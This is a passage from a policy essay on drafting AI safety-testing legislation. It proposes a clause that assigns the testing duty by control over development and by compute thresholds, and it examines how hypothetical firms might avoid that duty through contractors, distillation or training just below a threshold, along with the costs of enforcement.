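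Veil piercing lets a court disregard the separation between a company and its owner, usually because the owner dominated the company and abused its separate status. It is a last resort, since the claimant must prove the abuse after the harm occurs. Ball and Ramakrishnan also mention substantive consolidation, under which a bankruptcy court pools the assets and debts of related companies. This may help victims get paid, but it happens too late to make anyone test a model. The clause should also cover independent firms that develop a model together.

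To stop firms from using contractors to avoid the duty, the law should cover work a firm directs, much as the EU's definition covers a firm that "has" a model developed. It should also define direction, which the EU's definition does not, and bar firms from waiving the duty by contract. Cedar could still pay Birch to run the safety tests, but Cedar would be in breach if Birch never ran them.

A presumption puts the burden of proof on the firm. To escape the EU's systemic-risk duties, for example, a provider above the compute threshold must present arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. The Commission must hear the provider before rejecting its arguments and give reasons. Designation instead requires the regulator to act first. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. If a provider fails to report crossing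 the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

Drafters can't foresee every scheme, so tax law often includes a general anti-avoidance rule. A 2016 EU directive, for instance, requires tax authorities to ignore arrangements that lack valid commercial reasons and have, as a main aim, a tax advantage that defeats the law's purpose. An AI version might let a regulator ignore any step that a firm took mainly to escape a duty and that left the risk much the same. It would work against a shell company but do little about distillation, which nearly always has a commercial reason. It would also be awkward to apply to thresholds. If Alder trims a planned run to just under 10^26 FLOP, the risk barely changes, but a threshold implicitly permits firms to stay below it. The rule is therefore best used as a backstop against paper transactions that the specific clauses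 don't cover.

Advance rulings make vague tests more predictable, because a firm can describe its plan and the regulator will say whether the law will apply. The AI Act has a similar procedure for models above its threshold. If the European Commission accepts that a model does not pose systemic risk, the provider's extra duties end. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to be misleading, and the Commission may then reverse its decision.

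### A short clause, and the Alder chain

A function-based trigger for safety testing could combine several of these devices:

> (1) Whoever controls the development of a covered model must test it for severe risks before anyone outside the development team uses it. A firm controls development if it decides what the model is for or whether to release it, regardless of who does the work or the terms of any contract.
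>
> (2) A model is covered if producing its weights took more than 10^26 operations, including those used to train any model that its developer modified or distilled to make it. The regulator may also designate a model with comparable capabilities.
>
> (3) A firm that modifies or distils a covered model need not test the resulting model if the firm can show good reason to believe that its work did not raise the risk.
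>
> (4) Companies under common control share these duties.

Alder decided to train and publish a model that took 3×10^26 FLOP, so it must test the model before publishing the weights. Its revenue doesn't affect the trigger. The rest of the group shares the duty to test, so the parent can't leave that duty solely with a laboratory that can't afford the work.

Cedar's version is also covered, at 3.005×10^26 FLOP, even though Birch added only 1/600 of Alder's compute. The duty is Cedar's because Cedar chose the version's purpose and decided to publish it. Paragraph 3 gives Cedar an easier way to comply. If Birch reran Alder's safety tests and got the same results, that would be good reason to believe the risk had not risen. Birch's assurance that its training examples looked harmless would not be enough, because fine-tuning on harmless data can still weaken safeguards.

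Birch did not decide the system's purpose or release, so it has no obligations under this clause unless it keeps a copy and sells it. Dale only uses the finished system. Protecting the applicants requires a separate rule triggered by use in hiring, like Colorado's.

The clause is not functional all the way through, since its figure of 10^26 is only a proxy for danger.

### Trying to defeat the clause

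Naming Birch as the developer in the contract would not help Cedar, because the contract doesn't count under paragraph 1. Cedar could give Birch a real veto over the release, but then both firms would control development. To avoid the trigger, Cedar would have to let someone else decide both what its product is for and whether to publish it. Few companies would give up that much control over something they paid for, whereas Deliveroo could let its riders send substitutes without giving up much.

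Alder could avoid the testing duty more easily by declaring that all 4,000 of its employees belong to the development team. Under the clause as drafted, it could then spend a year using the untested model to write software and trade shares. The clause should instead require testing "before anyone uses the model for any purpose except developing or testing it". Using the model to build its successor would then trigger the duty too.

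The clause also misses a group of smaller models that work together if none of them is covered on its own. Paragraph 2 needs a power to designate such groups. Software that turns an existing model into an agent creates a similar gap, because it can add abilities that the original tests may not have covered, without changing the weights.

A developer can avoid a 10^26 FLOP threshold by stopping training at 9.9×10^25 FLOP. This works until the regulator designates the model, and the regulator may not know that the model exists. Requiring developers to send a short notice at half the threshold would help. The notice would take little effort, and a developer would have to train with about half as much compute to avoid sending it.

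Distillation is the most difficult trigger to draft. People post so much text from popular models online that almost any new training set may contain some of Alder's output. If that counted as distillation, nearly every later model would be covered, so the definition has to require deliberately training on a model's outputs to reproduce its abilities. But Cedar could then buy examples from a broker that doesn't name their source and claim it had no such intention. A duty to record where training data came from would make this riskier but not impossible.

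The clause is hard to enforce against a developer abroad with no local assets. A legislature can declare that the law applies to any model available in its territory, but it cannot collect a fine from that developer or delete the copies people have downloaded.

### What the clause would cost

"Control", "good reason" and "comparable" will all produce disputes. Even an apparently precise number can be disputed. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that American states might count compute differently, so the same model could be covered in one state but not in another with the same threshold. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a standard test and accepting a pass as good reason under paragraph 3.

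Fair notice matters more as penalties rise. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* puts the maximum fines for breaching the EU's model rules at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a firm with $5 billion in turnover, 3% is $150 million. It would be unfair to fine a firm that much because a regulator decided afterwards that its model had "comparable capabilities". Designation, like any use of a general anti-avoidance rule, should therefore normally apply only from the date of the decision and allow the firm time for testing. A firm that hid the facts has a much weaker claim to this protection.

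The clause also covers far more people than the EU's one-third rule. If 10,000 people published modified versions of Alder's model and each test cost $5,000, they would spend $50 million in total, mostly on testing harmless changes. Anyone removing the safeguards for a criminal purpose would ignore the law. Paragraph 3 is tolerable only if the standard test is automated and nearly free. Without such a test, it would be better to exempt modifiers unless they knew they had weakened the safeguards or had some other warning, as Williams and colleagues suggest.

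The regulator also has to check all this. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might exceed it. Reviewing all 327 at three days each would occupy four or five officials for a year. Reviewing the 10,000 modified versions at one day each would occupy about 45, so the regulator would have to rely on spot checks. One official could check a 2% sample in a year.

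Some avoidance isn't worth preventing. Yew and colleagues accept that loopholes may be inherent in written law, and that exploiting them sometimes leads to useful innovation. If a compute threshold encourages developers to make models cheaper to train without making them more dangerous, the public may benefit.

### Where the labour and financial comparisons fail

Employment is a good comparison for contracts, because the party that wants to avoid the duty often writes them. The comparison with finance applies to side agreements like the conduit guarantees, which a regulator would need to read as well as the list of shareholders.

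Labour inspectors deal with millions of employers, whereas only a handful of American companies are at the AI frontier. A regulator could know each of these companies and designate it by name, which would be unworkable for courier firms. Regulators lose this advantage further down the chain, where thousands of firms modify models. A few very rich companies may also find it easier to change the law than to avoid it, as the app companies did with Proposition 22.

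Late enforcement helps workers more than it would help AI safety. Spain can still pursue Glovo for unpaid contributions years after the riders did the work, and a bank that held too little capital can raise more. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, and CEPS notes that people can run them without the original safeguards. CEPS also cites Stanford's AI Index, which put the best closed model only 3.3% ahead of the best open one on a public leaderboard. An AI law therefore has to settle who must test a model before its release, when the facts may still be unclear.

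Legislators also cannot wait for courts to refine the test. The California Supreme Court chose the test for Dynamex's drivers 14 years after the company reclassified them. CEPS reports that AI agents' success rate on one set of cybersecurity tasks rose from 5% to 96% in about two years. A question raised by Ball and Ramakrishnan may soon need an answer: if a covered model discovers a much better way to train AI, and its developer uses that discovery to train a new model below the threshold, should the first model's compute count toward the new model's total? Under the clause above it would not, since the developer neither modified nor distilled the first model. A regulator with power to amend the definition could deal with this in months.

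Employment regulators also get much of their information from workers, who know their own hours and pay and have a reason to complain. If Alder skips a safety test, perhaps only a few of its employees know, and they have lost no wages. An AI regulator would therefore depend heavily on inspections and whistleblower protections.
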